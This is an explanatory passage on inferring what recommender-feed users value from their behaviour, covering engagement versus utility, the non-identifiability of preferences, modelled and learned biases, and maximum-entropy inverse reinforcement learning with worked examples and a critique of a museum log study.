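Looking at all of Ana's sessions instead of the average does not always distinguish two feeds. Feeds with the same average can differ in how much session lengths vary, but in this model they can also have exactly the same distribution of session lengths. A session's length is the sum of two independent counts, one governed by $q$ and the other by $p$, minus one, so swapping the values of $p$ and $q$ leaves the probability of every length unchanged. With $v = 6$, a feed with $p = 0.5$ and $q = 0.9$ gives a utility of 49, and a feed with $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.5$ gives a utility of 1. Both average 11 items, and no number of recorded session lengths could distinguish them.

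Users can also spend longer on less useful content without acting on impulse. Suppose $p = 0$, so that Ana always stops when she wants to. Short, clear repair videos with $v = 3$ and $q = 0.8$ give her 5 items and a utility of 10. A rambling series with $v = 1.5$ and $q = 0.9$ gives her 10 items and a utility of 5. She stays longer with the series because it takes her longer to get what she came for. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the most engaging content differs from the most useful, the engaging content either is more moreish or keeps users interested for longer while giving them less per item.

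Engagement can still be a useful guide. If no available content is very moreish and all of it has similar value, maximising session length loses the user little utility. For example, if $p$ never exceeds 0.05, $v$ stays within 0.05 of 2, and the best feed gives a session of 10 items, the paper's bound on the lost utility is about 1.1 out of roughly 10. Moreish content can also be good. Suppose $q = 0.9$ and value rises with moreishness, so that $v = 2 + p$. Ana's utility then climbs from 10 at $p = 0$ to about 14.7 at $p = 0.68$, before falling to zero near $p = 0.95$. Session length grows over this whole range, from 10 items to almost 30. To tell whether longer sessions are making Ana better off, a designer needs to know which side of the utility peak the feed is on.

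The difficulty remains when Ana picks from a menu. In an extension of the model, she sees previews of $d$ items and takes one on impulse if any tempts her. If each preview independently tempts her with probability 0.2, the chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.8^d$, which is 20% for one preview and 67% for five. A longer menu gives her better options but makes her less likely to choose among them calmly.

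Changing the interface can provide more information than passive observation. Suppose the platform adds a pause after every item, which cancels the item's impulsive pull and has no other effect. Ana's average session would shrink from 19 items to 18 on the first feed in the table, and from 19 to 10 on the second. This difference distinguishes the two feeds, but only under the designer's assumption that pauses act on impulse. If pauses merely annoy people, sessions may be shorter for that reason instead. How often users return also provides evidence, because Ana decides whether to open the app before any item has tempted her.

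The model simplifies a great deal by assuming that items are independent of one another and that users form no habits. It also defines the user's real preferences as her considered goals, which is a choice like the newspaper's. Kleinberg and colleagues leave open what $p$ and $q$ are on real platforms, so the model shows that long sessions can hide low value, but not how often they do.

Users who understand the system can also refuse items to change what it recommends later, as *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) points out. Suppose Ana wants calm music while she works, but when a pop track comes on, she lets autoplay run for 20 tracks on average, compared with 5 for calm music. A system that rewards long listening will recommend pop unless she refuses it often enough. If she always accepts calm music, she has to accept pop less than a quarter of the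 time for the system to favour calm music, because a quarter of 20 is 5. Many of her refusals are then attempts to train the system, and an analyst who treats each one as a sign that she dislikes the track will misjudge her taste.

### Why more data and simpler explanations do not help

So far the analyst has seen only session lengths. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, give the analyst everything. Assume that the analyst knows exactly what Ana would do in every situation, which means knowing her policy $\pi$. Her behaviour has two hidden causes: a reward function $r$, which represents what she wants, and a planner $D$, which turns what she wants into actions and includes all her biases and mistakes. The analyst looks for a pair that reproduces her policy:

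$$D(r) = \pi$$

Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner makes this equation true. The proof takes one line. Let $D$ be the planner that ignores its input and always produces $\pi$. This planner fits Ana's behaviour whether $r$ represents her as loving celebrity feuds, hating them or caring only about trains.

The table shows this for Ana's late-night viewing. The first three rows are versions of pairs that Armstrong and Mindermann construct for any behaviour.

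| What Ana wants | How she turns it into action | What would serve her |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly what she does, including the clips | She always does what she wants most | More clips |
| To avoid whatever she does | She always does what she wants least | No clips |
| Nothing | She follows a fixed routine | Any feed is as good as another |
| To be asleep by eleven | She gives too much weight to the next few minutes | No clips after eleven |

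All four rows predict that she will watch, but they call for different feeds. A platform therefore has reason to choose among them if it wants to serve her, though not if it only wants to forecast her viewing. The first row is the extreme case of revealed preference. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that revealed preference is often a reasonable approximation, but note that people who miss a goal within their reach did not necessarily want to miss it.

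This ambiguity can lead a system to choose a policy with high regret, which is the difference between the best policy's return and the chosen policy's return. Using a result by Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever policy a system adopts, its regret is at least half of the worst possible under some reward function that fits the evidence. Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that many reward functions also fit the behaviour of a perfectly rational user. Observing a rational user in enough different environments can remove the troublesome part of that ambiguity, but such observations may not remove it when the user's planner is unknown.

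The natural way to deal with the absurd explanations among these is to prefer simpler ones, as science normally does. Armstrong and Mindermann test this idea with a three-step argument based on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object.

1. Any pair that fits Ana's behaviour also contains her policy, because applying the planner to the reward produces it. So no such pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
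2. The absurd pairs are hardly more complex than the policy. A programmer who has the policy needs only a few more lines to write "give a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does, and always take the action with the highest reward".
3. A sensible pair needs much more. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they were willing to pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's biases would have to state the size of each such effect in each situation.

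A preference for simplicity therefore favours the absurd pairs. We can't even use it to tell whether Ana is pursuing her goals or avoiding them. If $(D, r)$ fits her behaviour, so does a pair that reverses the sign of the reward and has the planner minimise where the original maximised, and the reversal adds almost nothing to the length of the program.

The proofs of the first two steps and the reversal apply to programming languages that can express these basic operations briefly. In a contrived language, any pair could have the shortest program. The third step is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with evidence that judgements about rationality vary between cultures, between people, and within one person depending on the order of the questions. If a sensible account of Ana depends on judgements that sensible people disagree about, it contains information that isn't in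 her behaviour.

Ana's friends can tell that she would rather have gone to bed because they assume that people usually have reasons for what they do, that sleep matters to nearly everyone, and that gossip is tempting at midnight. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and argue that they can't have come from observation alone. The theorem doesn't rule out inferring what people value, but it shows that every method that succeeds has added assumptions to the data. Designers should be able to say which assumptions they added.

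### Adding known biases to the model

One option is to write down the mistakes that people are known to make. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, did this for false beliefs and for temptation. They represented temptation by hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies a reward that is $d$ steps away by

$$\frac{1}{1 + kd}$$

where $k$ sets how impatient the person is. With $k = 1$ and steps of a day, \$100 today beats \$110 tomorrow, because tomorrow's money counts as only \$55. But \$110 in 31 days beats \$100 in 30 days, at about 3.44 to 3.23. The same person changes their mind as the date approaches.

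A similar calculation applies to Ana's evenings. Suppose that a feud clip is worth 3 while she watches it and −2 one step later, and that going to bed is worth 0 at first and 2 one step later. Without discounting, going to bed is worth more, by 2 to 1. With discounting, it is still worth more when she plans nine steps ahead, by about 0.18 to 0.12. When the moment arrives, the clip is worth 3 − 1 = 2 and going to bed is worth 1, so she watches the clip.

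Evans and colleagues distinguish people who foresee this reversal from people who don't. In their grid of streets, Alice sets out for a vegetarian cafe by the shortest route, passes a donut shop and gives in. Beth has similar preferences but expects to be tempted, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. Beth's detour is informative because it would make little sense for someone who liked donuts best. Ana might do the equivalent by leaving her phone in the kitchen at night.

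The inference uses Bayes' rule. Each hypothesis $\theta$ specifies the person's utilities, beliefs, degree of impatience, level of random error and type, meaning whether they discount in this way and, if so, whether they foresee it. The probability of each hypothesis, given a sequence of actions $a$, is

$$P(\theta \mid a) \propto P(a \mid \theta)\, P(\theta)$$

In one test, someone chose the donut shop twice and the cafe once, taking Beth's detour to get there. Under a model that left out temptation, the person preferred donuts and the cafe visit was a random error. A model that included temptation gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the cafe. Evans and colleagues showed the same three episodes to 50 people, and 54% thought the person preferred the cafe.

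That result is weaker than it sounds. The reported margin of error is 7 percentage points, so the people may have been evenly split. The experiment also tests whether the model draws the same conclusions as human observers, not whether either is right, because nobody knew the imaginary diner's true preferences. Other tests give firmer support for the idea that observers think about temptation. After seeing evidence that Alice and Beth each preferred the cafe, 120 people rated explanations for their routes, and they gave the highest ratings to giving in to temptation and avoiding it. When other participants wrote their own explanations without that evidence, plain preferences and false beliefs, such as Alice not knowing about a closer donut shop, were more common.

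This approach adds an assumption that the designer's list of biases is right and a judgement about which part of the model represents what the person values. Evans and colleagues treat the undiscounted utilities as the preferences and the discounting as the flaw. Someone else could hold that Ana really values tonight more than tomorrow, and the model would fit her behaviour equally well.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with various biases and found that bias sometimes made their rewards easier to infer, as long as the observer knew which bias it was. Assuming the wrong bias made inference worse. In one example, a short-sighted person heads for a reward at the bottom of a grid because they can't see a reward at the top. An observer who assumes the person can see both rewards concludes that the bottom one must be nearly as good as the top one, or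 better. A recommender would make the same mistake if it inferred that a user prefers gossip to evening classes that the feed has never shown her.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) concludes from theory that a very mild error in the assumed link between reward and behaviour can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) examines the common assumption that people are noisily rational, which means they choose better actions more often than worse ones according to a particular formula. It finds that an analyst who wants to rank all possible policies correctly can be wrong about the amount of noise, but not about anything else in the formula.

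### Learning the biases from data

If assuming a list of biases is risky, a designer might instead train a neural network to learn how people plan. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried this on simulated agents that moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some agents planned perfectly. Others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident, or subject to temptation, which some foresaw and others did not. Each of the six types also had a noisy version, making 12 in all.

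Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, Shah and colleagues had to make assumptions about how an agent plans. They first assumed that it plans in the same way in all similar environments, so that many grids give evidence about one planner. This was not enough, because a perfect planner pursuing $r$ behaves the same way as a perfectly bad one pursuing $-r$, so they added one of two further assumptions.

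In the first method, the researchers knew the true rewards for 7,000 of the 8,000 grids. They trained the network on those grids to imitate the agent's planning, then held it fixed and searched for the rewards that best explained the agent's behaviour on the remaining 1,000. In the second method, they knew none of the rewards and assumed the agent was close to optimal. They started with a network trained to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit the agent's behaviour.

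The researchers scored each inferred reward by finding the optimal plan for it and measuring what fraction of the maximum true reward that plan earned. They also tested how well each method predicted an agent's moves after the walls had changed.

| Method | Reward earned, average of 12 agents | Reward earned, perfect planner | Moves predicted, perfect planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume the agent is optimal | 67.0% | 87.3% | 61.3% |
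| Assume the agent is noisily rational | 79.7% | 73.9% | 59.8% |
| Learn the planner from known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Learn both, starting near optimal | 86.4% | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Learn both, with no starting point | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The last row shows Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem in practice. Without the assumption that the agent was near optimal, the network predicted the agent's moves better than any other method, but the rewards it inferred were almost worthless. An engineer who chose among these methods by predictive accuracy, as recommender teams commonly do, would have picked the one that was worst at inferring rewards.

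Learning the planner beat assuming the wrong one on average, but Shah and colleagues were cautious about the gain because a neural network is only an approximate planner. When they replaced it with an exact planning calculation, the reward earned for the perfect planner rose from about 87% to 98.1%. The exact calculation worked very well for most agents without noise, but it earned under 9% for the noisy version of the perfect planner.

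Later work largely removed the loss caused by approximation. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) skipped the planner and trained a network to infer reward directly from behaviour, using many examples of behaviour with known rewards. On Shah and colleagues' grids, the network recovered nearly all of the available reward for every type of agent. It also worked when the behaviour was not an attempt to do the task. In a simulated robotics task, its input was the behaviour of an arm that reached towards a goal without ever picking up the object. A robot trained on the inferred reward covered 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for one trained on the true reward.

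The method's assumptions are harder to meet on a feed. Users must behave in the same way as the people in the training examples, so a network trained on lunchtime sessions may infer the wrong rewards from midnight ones. The training examples also need known rewards, which in these experiments came from the simulator. When those examples left out situations that a trained robot might later reach, the network sometimes inferred rewards that the robot could get without doing the task.

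Assuming that users are close to optimal would avoid the need for known rewards, but whether people use a feed that well is the point in dispute. If Ana's scrolling were nearly optimal by her own standards, session length would already be a fair guide to what she values. Assuming known rewards is more promising, but no simulator can supply them for Ana. The nearest substitute is to ask people what they got out of a session and match their answers to the log. Schwarzer and colleagues describe learning from such estimated rewards as an open problem, and a network trained on people's answers would also learn any systematic errors in them.

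## Fitting a reward to features with inverse reinforcement learning

Researchers who apply IRL usually assume that people are noisily rational instead of trying to learn how they plan. They then look for the reward that makes the recorded choices most probable. The assumption still carries risks, but a designer can do the calculation with a log of user behaviour and a list of features, and can interpret the result.

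The standard method uses a feature-based reward. A feature is a measurable property of a situation or item, such as its topic, length or position on the screen. If $f(s)$ is the list of feature values in state $s$, the reward is their weighted sum:

$$r(s) = \theta \cdot f(s) = \theta_1 f_1(s) + \theta_2 f_2(s) + \dots$$

Learning the reward then means using people's behaviour to find the weights $\theta$ on features that describe the item itself. X's score is also a weighted sum, but it adds up predicted reactions, using weights that somebody at X chose.

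### The procedure

Suppose the regional newspaper wants to fit a reward to its readers' sessions.

1. The designers choose the states, actions and features. A state might be the article on the screen, and an action might be opening a suggested article. A topic feature equals 1 if the article is on that topic and 0 if it isn't.
2. They estimate the transition probabilities by counting. If readers tapped "more local news" 1,000 times and got a council story 400 times, the probability of that transition is 0.4.
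3. They compute the average discounted feature counts. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reader who opens a crime story, a council story and another crime story has a count of 1 + 0.81 = 1.81 for crime and 0.9 for council news. The average over $m$ sessions is

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \sum_{t} \gamma^t f(s_t^i)$$

4. They write the reward as $\theta \cdot f(s)$ and start with any weights, such as zeros.
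5. They adjust the weights until simulated readers, who pursue this reward noisily, have the same average feature counts as the real ones.

*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) explains why the counts are the right thing to match. Because the reward is a weighted sum, a reader's expected return is $\theta \cdot \mu$. Simulated readers with the same counts as the real ones therefore have the same expected return under any weights, including the unknown true weights.

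Many different behaviours can match the same counts. Suppose half of the articles that readers open are about crime. Half the readers might open only crime stories and the other half none, or every reader might alternate between crime and other topics. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed choosing the most random behaviour that matches the counts, because any other choice would add a pattern that the counts don't require. In this example, each simulated reader would open a crime story with probability one half every time. If real readers tend to open several crime stories in a row, the designers need a feature for it, such as whether an article has the same topic as the last one.

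The version that Gleave and Toyer describe maximises causal entropy, which measures the randomness of people's choices and leaves out the randomness of what happens to them afterwards. Solving that problem gives simulated readers who choose action $a$ in state $s$ with probability

$$\pi(a \mid s) = e^{Q(s,a) - V(s)}$$

where

$$Q(s,a) = \theta \cdot f(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_{a} e^{Q(s,a)}$$

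$Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$, including the later rewards it leads to. $V(s)$ is a "soft" maximum of these values over the actions, slightly higher than the largest value when others are close to it. If the reward depends on the action as well as the state, $f(s,a)$ replaces $f(s)$.

To fit the weights, a computer works backwards from the end of the session to find $V$ and $Q$, then runs the simulated readers forwards to find their feature counts $\mu(\theta)$. The gradient, which gives the direction in which to move the weights, is the difference between the real and simulated counts:

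$$\nabla L(\theta) = \hat{\mu} - \mu(\theta)$$

If real readers open more crime stories than simulated readers do, the crime weight goes up. The computer repeats both passes until the difference between the real and simulated counts is close to zero. Because $L$ is the log-likelihood, the weights that match the counts also make the recorded choices most probable.

### A single choice worked by hand

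Suppose the newspaper shows each reader one screen with a sensational crime video and a useful explanation of the council budget. 60% of readers open the video, 30% open the explanation and 10% open neither. Each item has one feature, and opening neither has a reward of zero. Nothing follows the choice, so $Q$ is just the reward, and the model's probabilities are

$$P(\text{video}) = \frac{e^{\theta_1}}{e^{\theta_1} + e^{\theta_2} + 1}, \qquad P(\text{explanation}) = \frac{e^{\theta_2}}{e^{\theta_1} + e^{\theta_2} + 1}$$

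With both weights at zero, simulated readers choose each option a third of the time. The gradient is 0.60 − 0.33 = 0.27 for the video and 0.30 − 0.33 = −0.03 for the explanation. After one full step, simulated readers open the video about 40% of the time. The explanation's weight dips below zero at first and then climbs, because too many simulated readers are still opening neither. The fit settles where the probabilities match:

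$$\theta_1 = \ln\frac{0.6}{0.1} = \ln 6 \approx 1.79, \qquad \theta_2 = \ln\frac{0.3}{0.1} = \ln 3 \approx 1.10$$

The fit scores items by how strongly they attract choice. The feature names "sensational" and "useful" had no effect on the weights. Even if every reader who opened the video said in the weekly review that it had wasted their time, the weights would still be 1.79 and 1.10, because the reviews are not in the data.

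Economists reached the same formula separately in the field of dynamic discrete choice (DDC), which estimates people's preferences from sequences of choices. They usually want to predict the effect of a policy that nobody has tried. In their August 2026 review comparing DDC with IRL, Rawat and Rust give the example of Gillingham and colleagues, who used a model of Danish car ownership to work out what would happen if Denmark cut its very high tax on new cars and raised fuel tax.

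DDC and IRL explain the randomness differently. In DDC, people always choose what is best for them, and their choices look random because the analyst can see only some of their reasons. For example, a reader might open the budget explanation because it concerns her street. In IRL, the reader's behaviour is itself random, and analysts often treat that randomness as error. Both interpretations give the same weights, but they can lead to opposite decisions.

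Suppose the newspaper considers removing the budget explanation. If readers have hidden reasons for their choices, the screen's value to them is the soft maximum, which falls from $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$ to $\ln 7 \approx 1.95$. If they make mistakes, its value is the average weight of what they open, which rises from 1.40 to 1.54 because they can no longer open the explanation by mistake. The 60%, 30% and 10% are consistent with both accounts, so the designers have to decide which one they believe.

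### Choices that lead to other choices

IRL differs more from ordinary popularity scores when one choice affects the next. In the earlier example, Ana chooses between a sensational clip, after which her session ends, and a good tutorial. Suppose she picks each half the time. After the tutorial, the app offers her another, and she watches it 75% of the time and leaves otherwise. The reward for leaving is zero.

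The second screen gives the tutorial's weight, $\ln(0.75/0.25) = \ln 3 \approx 1.10$. The value of reaching that screen is $\ln(3 + 1) \approx 1.39$. On the first screen, Ana picks both options equally often, so they must have the same $Q$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the clip's weight is therefore

$$\theta_{\text{clip}} = 1.10 + 0.9 \times 1.39 \approx 2.35$$

A popularity count would score the clip and the tutorial equally. IRL gives the clip more than twice the weight, because by choosing it Ana gave up the chance of a second tutorial. This is sensible if she knew the clip would end her session. Otherwise, the extra weight reflects a sacrifice she never meant to make.

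Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on a problem where people do know what their choices lead to. They recorded 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh for 12 weeks and described each route by 22 counts, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns. They then gave the fitted model only the start and destination of each new trip. The route it rated most likely shared an average of 79% of its distance with the route the driver took. Predicting the fastest route gave 72%, and an earlier IRL method, which looks for a reward that scores the recorded routes above the alternatives by a clear margin, gave 75%.

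These are modest gains over a simple rule, but they show that the weights can predict real decisions. The taxi problem was much easier than predicting what someone will do in a feed, because drivers know the streets and the researchers knew where each driver was going. Ana can't see which posts come next, and she may have opened the app without a goal.

The 2008 method also handles random outcomes poorly, which matters more for feeds than for roads. A driver who turns left reaches the street on the left, whereas a user who taps "surprise me" can't know which item will appear. For random outcomes, Ziebart and colleagues used an approximation that multiplies the probability of each path by the exponential of its reward. Gleave and Toyer explain that this makes the simulated person seek risks, as if they could influence chance outcomes.

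For example, suppose "surprise me" gives Ana an item worth 5 with probability 0.1 and an item worth 0 otherwise, while a familiar series is always worth 2. A surprise is then worth 0.5 on average. The causal entropy version predicts that she will tap "surprise me" 18% of the time. The 2008 approximation predicts 68%, because $0.1 \times e^5$ is about twice $e^2$. Fitting that approximation to a feed with unpredictable results can therefore distort the weights even if Ana is as rational as the model assumes.

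### The museum study

*Towards Learning Reward Functions from User Interactions* (Li, Kiseleva, de Rijke and Grotov, 2017) was an early proposal to use IRL in search engines and recommenders. Li et al. argued that the usual measures hide differences between people. A child who searches for "panda" probably wants pictures, while an adult may want the Wikipedia article, but a system that counts clicks records the same success for both. They suggested learning a separate reward for each group.

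The experiment used five months of logs from an archaeological museum. Visitors carried a card that unlocked films, 3D images and texts at eight points, each with one topic and three objects. The logs held about 21,000 sessions, but only 4,694 had both some interaction and the necessary personal information, such as age. Of these, 1,135 belonged to children and 3,559 to adults.

Each state combined one of eight topics, one of three objects, and one of three lengths of stay: up to 30 seconds, 30 to 90 seconds, or longer. That made 8 × 3 × 3 = 72 states and 8 + 3 + 3 = 14 features. There were eight actions, one for moving to each topic. Li and de Rijke counted transitions in the logs and used the 2008 method to fit the weights for each group. The first two columns of numbers below are the topic weights they published, and the other two are the same weights minus each group's average.

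| Topic | Adults | Children | Adults, relative to average | Children, relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.36 | 1.50 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Entertainment | 0.91 | 1.24 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Religion | 1.05 | 1.22 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Appearance | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.18 | 0.06 |
| Trade | 0.42 | 0.77 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Death | 0.13 | 0.65 | −0.39 | −0.23 |
| Army | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.16 | −0.42 |
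| Architecture | −0.71 | 0.27 | −1.23 | −0.62 |

Children have a higher weight than adults on seven of the eight topics, including death (0.65 against 0.13). Li and de Rijke found the difference on death intuitive because children are more curious about scary things, but the higher weights across most topics suggest that something other than curiosity is raising them.

Every state has exactly one topic, so adding 1 to all eight of the children's topic weights makes every state worth 1 more. The predicted behaviour doesn't change, because the differences between topics stay the same and the model has no action for leaving the museum. The logs therefore can't determine the overall level of either group's topic weights, so we can't compare 0.65 with 0.13 directly.

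We can only compare how much children and adults like the topic of death by measuring it against a baseline within each group, and the result depends on the baseline. Relative to appearance, death scores −0.30 for children and −0.20 for adults, so children like it less than adults do. But relative to the average topic, it scores −0.23 for children and −0.39 for adults, so children like it more. We found no reason in the data to prefer either baseline.

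Even the second result could be an effect of noise. The formula assumes that everyone's choices are equally random, so a group that chooses more randomly gets weights that are closer together. The children's topic weights span 1.23 and the adults' span 2.07. Children may have milder preferences, or they may choose more randomly. If we take the distance of the death topic's weight from each group's average and divide it by that group's span, we get −0.19 for both groups, and the difference disappears.

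Some findings are unaffected by these changes because they concern the order of topics within a group. Food ranks first for both adults and children, and army has a higher weight than trade for adults but a lower one for children. Even these orderings may not reflect taste, because Li and de Rijke reported no margins of error, and other studies of the museum found strong influences on behaviour that their features left out.

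*Effects of Position and Time Bias on Understanding Onsite Users' Behavior* (Hashemi, Hupperetz and colleagues) analysed what appear to be the same logs. Visitors could go to the points in any order, but they mostly walked to the next one along or, second most often, back to the previous one. Li and de Rijke's reward depends only on where the visitor is, so it can't account for a nearby exhibit being easier to reach than a distant one. Fitting it to these logs therefore means treating a short walk as attraction to the next exhibit's topic.

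Hashemi and colleagues also reached the opposite conclusion about children and death. Visitors generally spent less time at each point as they moved through the exhibition, but children spent less time at the death exhibit, the seventh, than at the eighth. They concluded that children did not like the death exhibit, though neither group of researchers asked the children.

Crowding also influenced visitors, and its effect differed between adults and children. In *Skip or Stay*, Hashemi and Kamps looked at 2,001 occasions when a visitor found the next point occupied. If an adult was using it, adults waited 64% of the time and children 19%. If a child was using it, adults waited 35% of the time and children 52%. Without a feature for crowding, the reward would treat a child's skipping a busy exhibit as a lack of interest in its topic.

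The model's actions also make it hard to learn from viewing time. A visitor chooses a topic, and the transition probabilities then determine which object they look at and how long they stay. Viewing time is therefore a random outcome in this model rather than the visitor's decision, and the 2008 approximation handles such outcomes badly. To learn from it, a designer would have to include "keep watching" and "stop" among the actions.

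### Different rewards for the same behaviour

Rawat and Rust explain the general difficulty by counting unknowns. With the museum's 72 states and 8 actions, complete knowledge of behaviour would provide 72 × 7 = 504 independent probabilities, because the eight probabilities in each state add up to 1. A separate reward for each action in each state would require 72 × 8 = 576 numbers. So even if the analyst knows the transitions and the discount factor, there are 72 more unknown rewards than independent probabilities to determine them.

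One solution is to assume that the reward depends on only a few features. This helps, but some weights can still be undetermined even when there are fewer weights than probabilities. The museum model had just 14 weights, and the overall levels of its topic, object and length-of-stay weights were still undetermined. The other solution is to use an anchor action, whose reward the analyst assumes is known in every state. In Ana's example, leaving was the anchor.

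The table below shows how much the rewards depend on the anchor. The third column repeats the rewards from that example. The last column uses a trivial rule that Rawat and Rust describe, which sets each choice's reward to the logarithm of its observed probability.

| Ana's choice | How often she makes it | Reward if leaving is worth 0 | Log of the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| First screen: clip | 50% | 2.35 | −0.69 |
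| First screen: tutorial | 50% | 1.10 | −0.69 |
| Second screen: another tutorial | 75% | 1.10 | −0.29 |
| Second screen: leave | 25% | 0 | −1.39 |

Both sets of rewards reproduce Ana's behaviour perfectly. With the anchor, the clip is worth more than twice as much as the first tutorial, but under the logarithmic rule the two are worth the same, because that rule mixes what Ana gets from a choice with what she expects to get afterwards.

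The two sets belong to a larger family, which researchers call potential-based shaping. Take any reward $r$ and any function $h$ that gives a number to each state, and let

$$r_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, h(s') - h(s)$$

Rawat and Rust credit Ng and colleagues (1999) with showing that the new reward produces the same behaviour as the old one. The new reward subtracts $h(s)$ when Ana leaves a state and adds the discounted $h$ of the state she enters, so over a whole session these terms cancel except for an amount fixed by the state where she started. If $h$ is the soft value $V$, the formula gives the logarithmic rule.

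Shaping would be harmless if the app never changed, but a recommender is meant to change what people see next. Suppose the app now ends Ana's session after the first tutorial, just as it does after the clip. The anchored rewards predict that she will choose the clip 78% of the time, because the tutorial no longer leads to another, while the logarithmic rewards predict that she will still choose it 50% of the time. We can't use the old logs to choose between these predictions, because both sets of rewards fit them equally well.

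A feature-based reward can rule out the logarithmic version, because a model with one weight for tutorials can't give −0.69 to the first and −0.29 to the second. But this replaces one assumption with another, since someone may really value a second tutorial differently from the first. The anchor, which fixes the value of leaving at zero, is also an assumption that may be wrong. At lunchtime, leaving means going back to work, and at one in the morning it means getting some sleep. If Ana is noisily rational and sleep is worth 1 more to her than work, fixing both at zero makes a clip she watches at one in the morning look worth 1 less than it is to her.

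The discount factor causes a similar problem. The clip's weight is 2.35 if Ana cares about the next screen almost as much as the present one. If she ignores the next screen ($\gamma = 0$), the same choices give the clip a weight of 1.10, equal to the tutorial's. Rawat and Rust report that analysts often take the discount factor as known. Abbring and Daljord show that data can determine it, but only with suitable restrictions on the reward and the assumption that people have correct beliefs about what follows.

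That assumption, which economists call rational expectations, is easy to overlook because it is built into step 2 of the procedure, where the designers count how often one screen followed another and treat those frequencies as what readers expected. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis by Anderson and colleagues that avoided the assumption. The study could treat the server's reward as known, 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, so it used the choice of serve to estimate the players' beliefs. On a feed, both the reward and the readers' beliefs are unknown.

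Unlike most economists, platforms can run experiments. Cao and colleagues proved that observing the same agent in two environments with sufficiently different transitions determines the reward up to a constant. A newspaper could show two random groups of readers the same first screen, then different articles. The result applies only if readers are noisily rational in the assumed way, have the same reward in both groups and know what their version of the app will show them. New readers would need time to learn that.

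Sometimes the designers don't need the exact reward. Rawat and Rust note that some predictions are the same for every reward that fits the data, so an analyst can check whether the predicted effect of a planned change is one of them. Another safeguard is Bayesian IRL, which assigns a probability to each possible reward instead of choosing one. It would show the newspaper how uncertain the weights are, but Gleave and Toyer say researchers have only made it work in fairly simple environments.

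### What the weights are good for

Unlike a click count, the fitted reward has weights that designers can read and argue about, although it does not measure hidden value. If the newspaper finds a weight of −0.05 per minute of reading time, an editor can ask whether readers dislike long articles or just read them on the train and run out of time. Fitting a separate reward to each group can also reveal differences between groups, as long as the designers compare quantities that the data determine, such as the order of topics.

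The weights also apply to new items. Suppose they are 0.8 for cooking, 0.5 for a post by a friend and −0.05 per minute of length. A six-minute cooking video that a friend has just uploaded scores 0.8 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 1.0 before anyone has watched it. A dull video with the same topic, length and source also scores 1.0.

The formula can mispredict choices when the menu changes, because it treats every item as a completely separate option. If the newspaper adds a second crime video almost identical to the first, the formula gives the two videos a combined share of 12/16, or 75%, up from 60% for the first alone. But most readers who wanted the budget explanation would presumably still want it, and the other readers would divide their clicks between the two videos.

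Finally, a system can use the reward to plan whole sessions. *Optimizing Interactive Systems via Data-Driven Objectives* (Li, Kiseleva and colleagues, 2020) first treats the user as the agent and the system as the environment, and infers the user's reward. It then swaps the roles and lets the system change the transitions so that users can collect more of that reward. After each change, simulated users adapt and the process repeats.

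Li and colleagues tested this on 40 simulated systems with 64 states and four actions, where a quarter of the states gave users a reward of 1. When each action could lead to eight different states, optimising for the inferred reward raised the users' expected return from 1.98 to 4.04. Using the true reward raised it to 4.21, so IRL achieved over 90% of the possible gain. When each action could lead to 32 states, the return rose only from 1.50 to 2.45, about a third of the possible gain. They attribute the weaker result to the larger number of paths users might take. A feed with thousands of possible next items looks more like the 32-state case.

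Simulated users who behaved badly by their own standards reduced the gains further. In some tests, 60% of the sessions came from users who chose the action that a good user would be least likely to take. The return in those tests reached 3.41 with eight possible next states and 1.92 with 32.

In the simulations, all users of a system had the same reward, and that reward was a weighted sum of exactly the features that the method used. A real feed may not meet these conditions. Li and colleagues also take continued interaction as a sign of satisfaction, assuming that people keep using a system because they get something from it. But as Ana's visits to two different feeds showed, equally long sessions can differ greatly in value.

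## Learning rewards from large logs with neural networks

The museum model had 72 states and 14 features, few enough for researchers to list. On a large platform, a state includes everything the user has recently seen and done, so almost no state occurs twice and counting transitions is useless. Choosing features by hand is also hard when a video's appeal depends on its music, its opening seconds and what the user watched just before.

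A neural network learns its features from the user's history and the item, so nobody has to choose them by hand. Recorded examples of one state following another replace the table of transition probabilities. However, an editor can no longer interpret the weights, and the reward is less constrained. A large network can represent nearly all the rewards that fit the same behaviour, while a short list of features rules some of them out. With a large network, the reward that is learned therefore depends on the training procedure.

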